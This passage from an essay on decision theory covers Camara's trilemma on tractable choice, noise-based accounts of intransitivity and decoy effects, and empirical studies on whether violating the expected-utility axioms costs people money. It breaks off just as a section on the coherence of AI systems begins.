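- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Many people choose the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give them a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down would have given them a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

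Most people seem to bracket narrowly. In the experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), narrow bracketing best described 68–78% of the participants, depending on the experiment, while 6–13% considered their decisions together. But a shortage of computing power in Camara's sense can't fully explain this, because Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, few enough to compare by hand.

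In his model, someone who takes the worse pair can still satisfy the axioms, because the utility function applies to the whole list of gains and losses. She violates them if we judge her by her total wealth. His result is more restrictive on this second reading, because a function of total income is additively separable only if it is linear. An investor who cares only about her total income, satisfies the axioms and always decides in polynomial time must therefore be risk-neutral.

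Utility functions that treat the decisions differently allow more kinds of tractable procedure. In one of his examples, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy products like snow boots and petrol. Her need for each product depends on the city, but not on which other products she buys. She can therefore work out the best purchases for Chicago and for Los Angeles, one product at a time, and then choose the city. He calls procedures of this type dynamic choice bracketing.

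He measures linkage with a graph that has a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that the utility function can't separate. The consumer's graph is a star with the city in the middle. A graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest fully connected network we can reach by deleting dots and merging neighbouring ones. Assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, he proves that expected utility maximization is tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. So a chooser who satisfies the axioms in limited time must treat most decisions separately or in small linked groups.

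### The trilemma

An investor who cares about the square root of her total income doesn't have a utility function of this kind. If she must decide in polynomial time, she can't always maximize what she wants. She could still satisfy the axioms by choosing as if she had a simpler utility function, or she could give them up and aim for a combination that is good enough.

Camara compares these policies by their approximation ratio, the share of the best possible payoff that a procedure is sure to reach even on the menu that suits it worst. His Theorem 4 assumes that NP ⊄ P/poly. Roughly, this means that no program can solve problems like the host's in polynomial time, even with the help of a crib sheet prepared in advance for problems of each length, provided that the sheet is itself of polynomial length. Given this assumption, two things hold for objectives such as the square root of total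 income:

1. For any chooser who satisfies the VNM axioms and decides in polynomial time, the approximation ratio falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows.
2. A simple polynomial-time rule that breaks the axioms has an approximation ratio of at least one half, however many decisions there are.

He calls this a trilemma. A chooser can do any two of the following, but not all three: satisfy the axioms, decide in a reasonable time, and guarantee a reasonable share of the best payoff.

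The rule in the second part is greedy. It takes the decisions in order and at each one picks the option that adds most to the expected value of the objective, given the choices already made. Each choice is made as if all later decisions will yield nothing.

### Ninety-eight decisions

An example from his proof shows the difference. Suppose the investor faces 98 decisions, each between two options. Option B pays £1 if an event with a 2% chance occurs, and this event is the same in all 98 decisions. Option G pays £1 if an event with a 1% chance occurs, and this event is different for each decision. No two of these 99 events can happen together.

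An investor who takes each decision separately compares a 2% chance of £1 (B) with a 1% chance of £1. She takes B under any utility function that favours more money. After 98 such choices, she has a 2% chance of £98 and a 98% chance of nothing, so her expected payoff is 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20.

The greedy rule starts in the same way. At the first decision B adds 0.02 and G adds 0.01, so it takes B. At the second decision it compares

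- B again: 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.0283
- G: 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.03

and takes G. A second B would pay only when the first one did, and a second pound is worth less than the first. The comparison comes out the same way at every later decision, since another B would add about 0.008 and another G adds 0.01.

| Choices | Result | Expected square root of income |
|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2% chance of £98 | 0.20 |
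| G every time | 98% chance of £1 | 0.98 |
| Greedy rule: B once, then G | 99% chance of £1 | 0.99 |

Here the greedy rule finds the best combination, while deciding separately achieves a fifth of that combination's value. With 9,998 decisions and correspondingly smaller chances, deciding separately would achieve only 2% of the best value.

An investor who links her decisions in pairs does better on this menu. If she applies the square root to the income from each pair, she takes one B and one G from every pair and expects 0.63. But she does badly on another menu, where one decision in each pair offers nothing and the remaining 49 form the same trap. Her utility function treats those 49 separately from one another, so she takes B in all of them and gets 28% of the best payoff. Camara's proof generalizes this construction. If a chooser satisfies the axioms and decides in polynomial time, then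 however she links her decisions, she treats a large set of them separately from one another, and Camara builds the trap from that set.

The greedy rule also leads to mistakes. Suppose some event has a 51% chance. An investor first chooses either £1 if it happens or £1 if it doesn't, and then either £1 if it happens or nothing. An investor who follows the rule bets on the event both times, for an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72. Betting against the event first and on it second would guarantee £1, which has a utility of 1.

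The rule's payoff can't fall below half the best possible payoff, because returns diminish. Fixing a choice can put a better combination out of reach. But the rule picks the option that adds the most at the time, and a rejected option would add no more alongside later choices than it would have added then. Each choice therefore loses at most as much as it gains. Over all the decisions, the total loss is at most the total gain, which is the rule's final payoff, so the best possible payoff is at most twice that.

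### How far from the axioms?

The greedy rule isn't a very dramatic violation. It gives the first decision absolute priority over the second, the second over the third, and so on, much as take-the-best does with cues. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, and it breaks only continuity. Camara notes that we can think of it as the limit of an ordinary utility function,

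ū(x₁) + ε·ū(x₁, x₂) + ε²·ū(x₁, x₂, x₃) + …

as ε shrinks to zero, where ū is the objective applied to the results listed. For any finite set of menus, some small ε will reproduce the rule's choices exactly. An observer who watched the investor all her life might never find a choice that the axioms forbid.

He anticipates this objection and offers two rules that depart further from the axioms. One starts with any chooser who satisfies the axioms in polynomial time, compares that chooser's choice with the greedy rule's, and takes whichever has the higher expected payoff. When many separate decisions are combined, this rule never does worse than the original chooser and sometimes does better, and it keeps the guarantee of one half. But it violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if you choose X when you could have had Y, you shouldn't choose Y from another menu that also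 contains X.

If the investor also used this improved rule to choose between single pairs of lotteries, she could even go in circles. Suppose the original chooser maximizes expected income, and there are three lotteries:

| | Expected income | First thing the greedy rule looks at | Expected square root of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 10% chance of £20 from the first source | £2.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
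| Y: £1 for sure from the second source | £1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Z: 64p for sure from the first source | £0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both rules select X over Y, so she takes X. They give different answers for Y and Z, and she takes Y because it has the higher payoff in the last column. They give different answers again for Z and X, and she takes Z. So she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

With only two lotteries, she should just compare the last column. But if she does that for short menus and uses a shortcut for long ones, her choices will depend on the menu's length, and no single utility function will fit them.

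The other rule applies when only the largest payment matters, as with the bettor who has a use for only one pound. The chooser first solves an easier problem in which she may take fractions of options, then uses those fractions as her probabilities of picking each option. This guarantees about 63% of the best payoff, but it makes her decisions partly random, and an expected utility maximizer randomizes only between options she considers equally good.

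The approximation ratio compares expected values of the investor's objective, so expected utility is still the standard of success for all these rules. By that standard, a perfect maximizer would beat them all if she had the time. The theorem therefore doesn't support Allais preferences. It shows that a chooser with limited time may achieve higher expected utility if she doesn't choose like somebody who maximizes it.

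### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these guarantees concern the worst menu, and the menu with 98 decisions is peculiar. If the 2% events were independent of one another, and the 1% events were too, taking B every time would give the investor an expected payoff of about 1.25, against 0.76 for taking G, so deciding separately would be exactly right. The theorem doesn't establish how often real investors face menus on which deciding separately does badly. The correlation behind the bad result is plausible, since shares tend to fall together, but a method with an approximation ratio near zero can still do well on almost every menu a person will see.

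In a later article, *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara answers critics who object to worst-case analysis. Suppose a program solves 99% of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. A sensible person would run it for a minute and guess if it hadn't finished. Camara agrees that this is reasonable, but points out that the axioms don't allow it, because they require the right choice every time. So in his view the problem is the definition of rationality. This seems a good answer to complaints about the standard of tractability, but it doesn't help with the approximation ratio, a worst-case measure that he chose himself. There he has to rely on the improved rule, which is at least as good as the rule it is compared with on every menu built from separate decisions.

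Another objection is that people aren't computers. He replies in the same article that the results hold anyway, as long as people can't quickly solve problems that computer scientists consider fundamentally hard. If somebody could, we could use her choices to solve those problems.

The results also concern what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, so they don't show that any particular menu is too hard. Camara notes that a program can memorize the best choice for any finite list of menus and still run in polynomial time. For consumers who choose bundles of goods without risk, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman showed in 2011 that if any utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a tractable one does too. So it would be hard to tell from anyone's actual choices whether the trilemma had affected them.

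The work has not yet appeared in a journal, but according to Camara's website, the *Journal of Political Economy* has asked him to revise and resubmit it. The paper won two awards at a computer science and economics conference in 2022, and Camara (2024) made the same claims in a workshop talk of the same title.

### Noise after the evidence is in

The investor computes slowly but exactly, whereas a brain makes errors as it computes. Errors can make choices inconsistent by accident, as in the program that estimated utilities from a hundred simulations, and such inconsistencies don't help the agent. Some psychologists claim that noise can also make a systematically inconsistent rule better than a consistent one.

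Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied how people compare options when the evidence arrives bit by bit. In their model, people see two streams of values in pairs and judge which stream is better overall. An ideal observer would add up each stream and compare the totals. According to the model, people instead use "selective integration", counting the higher value in each pair in full and giving the lower one less weight.

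Like take-the-best, this rule ignores information. It can still pay, because the model also includes "late" noise, which corrupts the decision after the senses have done their work. To see why it matters, suppose that a lower value counts for half:

| | First | Second | Third | True total | Selective total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 140 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 |

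A is better by 10, and selective integration increases this difference to 40. If late noise with a standard deviation of 20 then affects the difference, the observer who adds correctly will pick A about 69% of the time, and the observer who integrates selectively will pick it about 98% of the time.

The rule fails when the better stream's total depends on one large value. If A's values are 80, 40 and 40, the true totals are the same as before, but the selective totals are 120 and 125, and the selective observer picks A only 40% of the time. If the first kind of case is three times as common as the second, she will be right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for correct addition. Without late noise, she would be right 75% of the time, compared with 100% for correct addition. So whether the bias improves accuracy depends on how much late noise there is and how often the better option also wins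 most of the separate comparisons.

Adding correctly and then multiplying both totals by four would also turn a lead of 10 into a lead of 40. In principle this would be better, since it distorts nothing, but it requires totals of 640 and 600, whereas the selective totals are smaller than the true ones. Neurons can't fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a rule that enlarges differences without enlarging totals may be the best available.

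### A cycle as a by-product

The same rule makes choices intransitive. Take three streams with the same total:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each at two of the three moments. With the lower value at each moment halved, the winner of each pair scores 55 and the loser 45, so the observer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

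Tsetsos and colleagues report three experiments in which people's choices followed selective integration. In a fourth, which tested for such a cycle, people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, the requirement that if someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. People with more late noise also relied more on the selective rule. This is expected if the rule is an adaptation to noise, but a correlation across people can't show that noise led anyone to adopt it. In later work with brain recordings, people judged which of two streams of bars had the higher or lower average height, and selective integration again fit better than a model without the bias.

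The violations don't prove that anyone had circular preferences at any one time. Suppose a person's ranking on each trial is equally likely to be A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking is transitive, but she will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two times out of three each. Other researchers have shown how to interpret the selective integration model in terms of fluctuating preferences like these. The distinction between circular and fluctuating preferences matters less for the question of success, because the person's earnings depend on her long-run pattern of choices, which is inconsistent in either case.

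A more important limitation is that the cycle has no benefit of its own. The three streams have equal totals, so no choice between them is a mistake. If we add 1 to each of C's values, C becomes the best of the three, but the selective observer still picks B over C. The rule helps because it gets other, noisier comparisons right more often. Its cycles are a side effect that does no harm when the options are tied and a little harm when they are close. An agent that could keep the protection against noise without the cycles would do better.

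### Decoys as evidence

Noise may also explain a well-known effect of the menu on people's choices. In an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15, and a third gamble, the decoy. The first two gambles are both worth about $10 on average. Sometimes the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize, but not worse than the second in both. Sometimes it was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse in both respects than the second gamble but not the first. In about 20% of such pairs of problems, people chose whichever gamble was better than the decoy in both respects, and so switched when the decoy changed. Experimenters have found this "attraction effect" in choices between beers, cars and restaurants, and similar context effects in birds, bees and amoeba-like organisms.

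An option that nobody wants shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, so many psychologists took the effect as proof that people don't maximize value. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that a value maximizer who couldn't calculate precisely would show the same effect.

The chooser has a rough estimate of what each gamble is worth, and she can see which probabilities and which prizes are larger than others. She can easily tell that 83% is more than 78%, but she is prone to error when multiplying 0.83 by 12 in her head. She then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of information.

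The decoy, D, is useful to a chooser because it gives her evidence about how A compares with B. Suppose all six rankings of the three options are equally likely, and you learn only that A is better than D. Three rankings remain, which from best to worst are A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D. A is ahead of B in two of them, so the odds that A is better than B are now two to one, even though you have learned nothing about B itself. A chooser whose estimates for A and B are nearly equal has good reason to let this evidence decide between them.

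Howes and colleagues tested the idea by simulating millions of choices among randomly generated gambles. One simulated chooser only calculated, and the other also used comparisons. With exact calculations, both did as well as possible. As the calculations became noisier, both earned less, but the earnings of the chooser that used comparisons fell less. In simulations of Wedell's problems, this chooser never showed the attraction effect when its calculations were exact, and showed it more often as they became noisier. With three adjustable parameters, the model came within about 1.2 percentage points of Wedell's results on average. It also reproduced the absence of the effect in his control condition, where both of the other gambles offered a larger prize than the decoy.

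Other evidence for the model is more mixed. Its predictions for "phantom" decoys, which people can see but not choose, agree with some experiments and not with others. People also show less of the effect when they are in a hurry, although haste should make their calculations worse. The model can account for this if haste also makes the comparisons unreliable, but this assumption makes the model harder to refute.

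If the account is right, the chooser learns something from the extra option, as in Sen's example of tea and cocaine. Her choices among gambles with stated odds still break the same consistency condition that the polite guest's choices break. But she maximizes expected value given what she can observe, so her procedure is boundedly optimal, meaning it is the best one she can carry out within her cognitive limits.

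Violations of independence may have a similar explanation. When all calculations have limited precision, an agent can come close to maximizing reward by distorting values and probabilities the way people do. In two experiments, people adjusted their distortions when the experimenters changed which ones earned the most reward. Some economists prefer a simpler explanation. *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, mentions recent work suggesting that the familiar anomalies may just be regularities in the noise. In the speaker's own model, people combine imprecise calculation with simple shortcuts, so it remains unclear how much of their inconsistency is useful.

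The argument about decoys also depends on where the options come from. If they are a random sample, it is sound to infer from "A beats D" that A is probably good. In Wedell's experiment, beating a decoy gave no information about a gamble's value, because he had chosen the decoys and the main gambles were worth the same. In a shop, the inference can be misleading, because the seller may have added an overpriced model to make another look good.

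The attraction effect probably does limited damage. In most experiments on it, the two main options are about equally valuable, so people lose almost nothing by switching between them. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) varied the difference in expected value between the options. The effect persisted when one option was somewhat better and vanished when the difference was large. A seller might therefore use a decoy to move a customer between two products of similar value, but would find it much harder to sell her a bad one.

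## Whether people who violate the axioms do worse

Money pumps and models of foraging animals show only what an inconsistent agent could lose or gain. Arkes and colleagues reviewed the published research to find out what inconsistent people actually lose.

They first searched for articles on money pumps and Dutch books that also mentioned transitivity or intransitivity. They checked the titles and abstracts of all 107 they found, and read the whole article whenever it seemed to contain a test. None described a person who had been repeatedly exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options.

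They then searched for other kinds of inconsistency:

- Preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. Of 1,036 articles, four tested whether people lost anything by it.
- Framing effects, in which people choose differently when someone describes the same facts in another way. Among hundreds of studies, the only sign of a cost came from some experiments on negotiation. Students who saw the bargaining in terms of losses usually reached fewer settlements, which could lower their course grade, but sometimes the two sides made more profit between them.
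- Choices that change when another option joins the menu, as in the attraction effect. None of 200 publications demonstrated a cost.

Finally, Arkes and colleagues asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought one new study was worth a closer look. Its participants placed bets that broke a rule of probability, but the money was hypothetical.

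Arkes and colleagues warn that the lack of evidence doesn't show that violations are harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have looked for it, found none, and been unable to publish. The number 107 also means little unless we know how many of those researchers tried to money-pump anyone. And none of the searches covered the VNM independence axiom. The "independence" in the review is the condition on menus that Sen's polite guest breaks, so the review provides almost no evidence about Allais preferences.

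### Trading against reversals

The four studies of preference reversals are more informative because the experimenters took people's money. Arkes and colleagues explain how this works using two lottery tickets with about equal expected value. Ticket A has a high chance of a small prize, and ticket B has a lower chance of a large one. A woman with $2 would choose A over B, but she prices A at $3 and B at $5.

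| | Cash | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2 | None |
| She buys B for $5 | −$3 | B |
| She swaps B for A | −$3 | A |
| She sells A for $3 | $0 | None |

She likes each trade or at least doesn't mind it, and she ends with nothing. If her prices measure what the tickets are worth to her, she prefers A to B, B to $4, and $4 to A, which is a cycle. But the prices she named are the lowest at which she would *sell*, and the first trade works only if she would also buy at that price. Someone who asks more for a ticket she owns than she would pay for it could refuse to buy B for $5, and then the trader couldn't make the first trade.

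Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the first of these experiments in 1985. Chu and Chu followed in 1990, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in 2003, and Cherry and Shogren in 2007. Arkes and colleagues report these results:

| Experiment | Before the trades | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | Few reversals | As many reversals, but the average loss fell by 39% |
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
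| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 reversals | 1 reversal, after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | 33% of choices | Half that after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | Not reported in the review | No reversals in 52 of 54 people after three rounds |

Arkes and colleagues count this as evidence for their position. Hardly anyone remained a money pump for long, so we can't calculate people's lifetime losses by multiplying the loss from one trade by the number of reversals in a psychologist's questionnaire.

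But the same experiments can also support the other side. All four were designed to look for money lost through inconsistency. In three of them, people avoided further losses by becoming more consistent, as Grace's argument about incentives predicts. They changed their answers after losing a few dollars, without being taught the axioms.

The 1985 experiment fits this account less well, since only the size of the losses fell. People could have lost less by bringing their prices closer together while remaining inconsistent. If the woman with $2 priced B at $4.20 instead of $5, she would still have a reversal, but the trader would make $1.20 instead of $2.

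Losing money seems to matter more than practice. Many experiments on reversals use two bets that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic devised in 1971:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

Many people choose the first bet but price the second higher. When Cox and Grether had people price such bets in an auction, these reversals became much rarer over five rounds. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden ran six rounds with real money and found no decline in reversals. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, where people choose the second bet but price the first higher.

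None of these three experiments had a trader who exploited the reversals. The first bet is worth $3.86 on average and the second $3.85, so someone who picks the less valuable one loses about a cent. It isn't surprising that people are slow to learn from such a small loss. Many inconsistencies outside the laboratory, where there is usually no trader either, probably also lead to losses too small for people to learn from quickly.

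One reviewer of the article argued that many analysts in financial markets search for profits created by other people's incoherence. Arkes and colleagues doubt that these investors' mistakes are incoherent. Stock returns vary with the weather, for example, and an investor who buys because the sun is out may be foolish without contradicting himself.

### Inconsistent people who did no worse

The experiments with a trader were designed so that inconsistent choices would lose money. Two other studies tested whether inconsistent people do worse when nobody is trying to exploit them.

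For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) interviewed 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Of these men, 123 said they were economists. On the published estimates, the test detects 68% of cancers, and 34% of men with a positive result have cancer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the second figure divided by the first must equal the share of men with cancer divided by the share who test positive. Here that ratio is one half. An economist who answered 40% for the first figure and 20% for the second would be consistent with that ratio, even though both answers are wrong.

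The researchers measured each man's consistency by how well his answers fitted this rule, and his accuracy by comparing his beliefs about the risk of prostate cancer with published estimates. On average, the men thought that 27% of men get the disease at some point and 6% die of it, against published figures of about 18% and 3%. The consistent men were, if anything, less accurate than the others. Arkes and colleagues, who give the sample as 125 academics, report zero correlation between consistency and accuracy, and say that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

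The study had a 96.7% chance of detecting a correlation of one third, but the same calculation gives it only about a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. It would also be surprising if the two measures were closely related, because a man can use Bayes' rule to work out how his beliefs about a test should fit together, but he can't use it to find out how many men get prostate cancer.

Consistency also didn't predict who had taken the test. The men relied more on doctors and relatives than on their own beliefs about the risk, and only 36% said they had weighed the pros and cons. Berg and colleagues found no evidence of economic loss from inconsistency, but they didn't follow anyone's health or finances. The study measured consistency of belief, and a man with inconsistent beliefs could still satisfy all four VNM axioms when choosing among lotteries with known odds.

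The other study found that inconsistent people did *better*. Arkes and colleagues report that Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems and measured the consistency of their preferences over time in three ways. Those who violated time-consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk, household income, success at school and other characteristics.

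Consistency over time isn't one of the VNM axioms either. Someone may prefer £10 today to £11 tomorrow, and also prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day she will want to switch to the £10, but on any given day she may rank all lotteries by expected utility. So only the part of the result about expected utility bears directly on the axioms.

That part is less surprising given the earlier example of the cautious person who prefers a sure £100 to a 20% chance of £1,000. She satisfies the axioms and earns £100 each time, while someone who chooses between the two options by tossing a coin is inconsistent but earns £150 on average. If many of the consistent people in an experiment are cautious or impatient, the inconsistent ones may well earn more.

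Adjusting for attitudes to risk should remove some of this effect, though it is hard to measure the attitude of someone who keeps changing her mind. The person who earns the most in the example takes the gamble every time, so she is consistent too. The study may therefore show only that inconsistent people can earn more than consistently cautious ones.

### Consistency and wealth

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which compared the choices of people in the Netherlands in an online experiment with their household wealth.

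The 1,182 participants belonged to a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid out one of its two accounts, each with a 50% chance. A point was worth €0.25 in either account, but points usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed between decisions.

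The researchers scored each person on Afriat's efficiency index. The average was 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. In an earlier experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.95. According to the 2013 draft of *Who Is (More) Rational?*, the Dutch scores were lower among people with low incomes (by 3.3 percentage points), people with little education (2.6) and older people (5.1), and women scored 2.4 points lower than men.

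The draft then compares households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. Households had about 18% more wealth if the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher, which would be about €17,000 for a household at the median of €93,000. The sample was 517 households, and if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time. The estimate falls to 15% when younger households are included, and the published article gives a range of 15–19%.

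These effects are large for a short computer task, so the score may partly reflect something else, such as a household's past earnings, which its present income measures poorly. For 449 of the households, the researchers also had incomes from two and four years earlier, and adding these barely changed the estimate. In a 2011 draft of the same paper, adding risk tolerance and the results of a personality test also made little difference.

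The main estimate leaves out 74 households with negative wealth because it uses the logarithm of wealth, which is undefined for negative numbers. The omission matters because those households may have made some of the most expensive financial mistakes. When wealth was measured in euros instead, the link was still large but less certain (p = 0.054).

A high score also doesn't mean that someone has chosen well. A person who puts all her points into the first account every time gets a perfect score of 1, even though she often buys expensive points when equally good ones are cheaper. Twenty-nine people did roughly this. A person who always buys the same number of points in both accounts also scores 1. Following a simple rule of thumb can therefore look like perfect rationality, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have been consistent only because a rule spared them the effort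 of working out what they wanted.

To catch the first kind of mistake, they combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so a sensible person shouldn't care which was which. With the combined choices, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

Since the index can't detect violations of independence, any consistency that makes people richer here is the kind that completeness and transitivity require.

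The drafts and the published article use the same panel, so their agreement isn't a replication. Stango and Zinman used the same interface to study consumers in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (2020), and others could use it to test the link with wealth in another country.

### Six per cent of the shopping

Experiments may exaggerate inconsistency, because the task is unfamiliar and the stakes are low. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) instead used checkout scanner records to track what 494 American households bought at four grocery stores as prices changed over two years, between 1991 and 1993.

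Of these households, 396 contradicted themselves at some point. The typical money-pump cost, or what a trader could have made from these contradictions, was about 6% of food spending. For a household spending the average of $213 a month, that is about $12.80.

The trader is fictional, as Echenique and colleagues say, so the households didn't lose $12.80 to anyone. The households may also have been consistent. The prices in the data sometimes differed from what people paid at the till, and when the researchers ran a test, they couldn't rule out that such errors explained the contradictions. But they acknowledge that their test tends to err on the side of finding people rational, so it doesn't show that the households were consistent.

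Poorer, older and less educated households had more severe contradictions, as in the Dutch experiment. This makes it less likely that the Dutch result only reflected skill with a computer mouse. But we can't tell from this whether inconsistency makes people poor. Poorer people may have less time to compare prices, and older people may have had less schooling.

The pump and Afriat's index can give different results for the same shopper. Afriat's index is based on the smallest change that would break a cycle, while the pump adds up the trader's profit over the whole cycle. Suppose two choices in a three-choice cycle are exact ties and the third is a big mistake. Shrinking the budgets by a fraction of a penny breaks the ties, so Afriat's index is practically 1, but a trader could make a lot of money from the third choice. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions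 of the money pump, which correspond to different notions of utility maximization. A study might find a link between consistency and wealth with one measure but not with another.

Researchers have also studied decision-making competence by giving people a battery of problems and comparing their scores with how their lives are going. Parker and Fischhoff (2005) found that people who did badly on such a battery also took more harmful risks. Arkes and colleagues don't accept this as evidence that incoherence is harmful, because the study didn't relate violations of coherence in particular to the outcomes. A battery can mix problems about consistency with problems that have right answers, and people who are careless or bad with numbers will probably do badly on both.

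### Which axioms people break

To find out how much violating the axioms harms people, it helps to know which axioms they violate. Economists have studied Allais's choices for decades and proposed many theories that drop independence but keep the other axioms. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms together and found that independence accounted for less of people's departure from expected utility than the other axioms did.

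Their 168 participants, from two Californian universities, each made 50 decisions. In each one they divided a budget among three assets, exactly one of which would pay, with equal chances. The researchers then asked how far the budgets would have to shrink for the choices to meet three standards, each stricter than the one before:

| Standard | Met exactly | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some ranking explains the choices | 16.1% | 63.1% |
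| The ranking also respects monotonicity | 0% | 28.0% |
| The ranking also fits expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Monotonicity means that a person never takes one lottery when another gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose there are just two assets, equally likely to pay, and the first costs $1 a unit and the second $2. Someone who buys one unit of the first and two of the second for $5 violates monotonicity, because she could have bought two of the first and one of the second for $4. She would have had the same chance of each payment and a dollar left over.

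The VNM axioms alone don't forbid this, because they don't require anyone to like money. But it is clearly a mistake for anyone who does, whatever their attitude to risk.

Budgets had to shrink by an average of 12.5% to meet the second standard, and by another 2.3% to meet the third. The first reduction was larger than the second for 85.1% of the participants, and 38.7% needed no further reduction to meet the third standard. So a theory that gives up independence but keeps the other axioms, as Buchak's does, could explain only a little more of these people's behaviour than expected utility can.

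Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories of intransitive preference can't account for their data either. With three assets, a person's choices can form a cycle of three or more without any two of them directly contradicting each other. But everyone who had a cycle in this experiment also had at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other.

Each asset in the experiment had a one in three chance of paying, so no one was offered a 1% chance. People may violate independence much more when a choice involves certainty or a very small probability, as Allais's does. But the participants could still have violated independence here. When the researchers simulated people who respected monotonicity but otherwise chose at random, only about a fifth of them came within 10% of expected utility.

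All this makes the link between consistency and wealth more plausible but less interesting. Other things being equal, someone who often pays extra for the same chances will end up poorer, and no defender of inconsistent choice recommends doing this. We can learn little from her losses about a resolute agent with Allais preferences, or about the graduate who can't rank her two careers. There seems to be no study of whether people like these two end up worse off.

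### Separating the causes

It may not be possible to tell from someone's choices whether she has made a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying mistakes, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. One pattern they studied was the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a larger one that is likely but not certain, but choose the larger prize when both chances shrink in the same proportion. The agent in the ticket example did this.

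The first method checks whether people understood the problem, and its results gave no reason to treat the effect as a mistake. The second measures how confident people are in their choices, and its results implied that failing to show the effect was the mistake. The third looks for the same pattern in similar tasks that involve no risk, where it would clearly be an error. People did show the pattern there, which suggests that it is a mistake in risky choices too, but much of it came from people who hadn't realized that these tasks were free of risk. Among people who had understood, the effect remained strong in the risky tasks and was much weaker in the riskless ones. So at least some people who violate independence may be choosing what they want rather than making a mistake.

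This is a problem for any study that treats a low score as a sign of poor decisions. There are others:

- Intelligence, schooling and patience may make people both more consistent and richer.
- Wealth may cause consistency, because people with savings get more practice at financial decisions.
- A participant who is bored or in a hurry will look inconsistent, even if she takes great care with her own money.
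- A single score can combine random slips, violations of monotonicity and violations of independence, which may have quite different costs.

An experiment that changes people's consistency would address these problems better than adding more controls to a survey, which can't fully solve them. The experiments with traders suggest how to run one. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups. One group would make choices against a trader who exploits their contradictions, and the other would make the same choices for similar pay, with no trader. If the group that faced the trader became more consistent in new tasks and later did better in their own affairs, general ability and prior wealth couldn't explain the difference.

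Other groups could face a trader who exploits only one kind of violation, such as paying extra for the same chances or making Allais's choices. The researchers would have to ask everyone some questions twice to separate lasting preferences from mistakes. They would also have to decide in advance how to measure success, since a treatment that makes people more cautious might reduce their average earnings while giving them more of what they want.

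Wealth would be a poor outcome to measure, because it depends on so much else. If the training raised consistency by half a standard deviation, and the whole Dutch correlation were causal, the trained group would end up about 9% wealthier. Given how much wealth varied in the Dutch sample, a study would need roughly 10,000 people to detect this difference reliably, and years for the money to accumulate. A difference in overdraft fees or in the prices people pay for identical goods would appear much sooner.

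## Whether more capable AI systems are more coherent

When Omohundro predicted that self-improving machines would come to act roughly like rational economic agents, nobody had a machine to test this on. Researchers can now give the same choices to dozens of large language models, from weak to very capable, and check whether the more capable ones choose more consistently.

### How to find out what a model prefers

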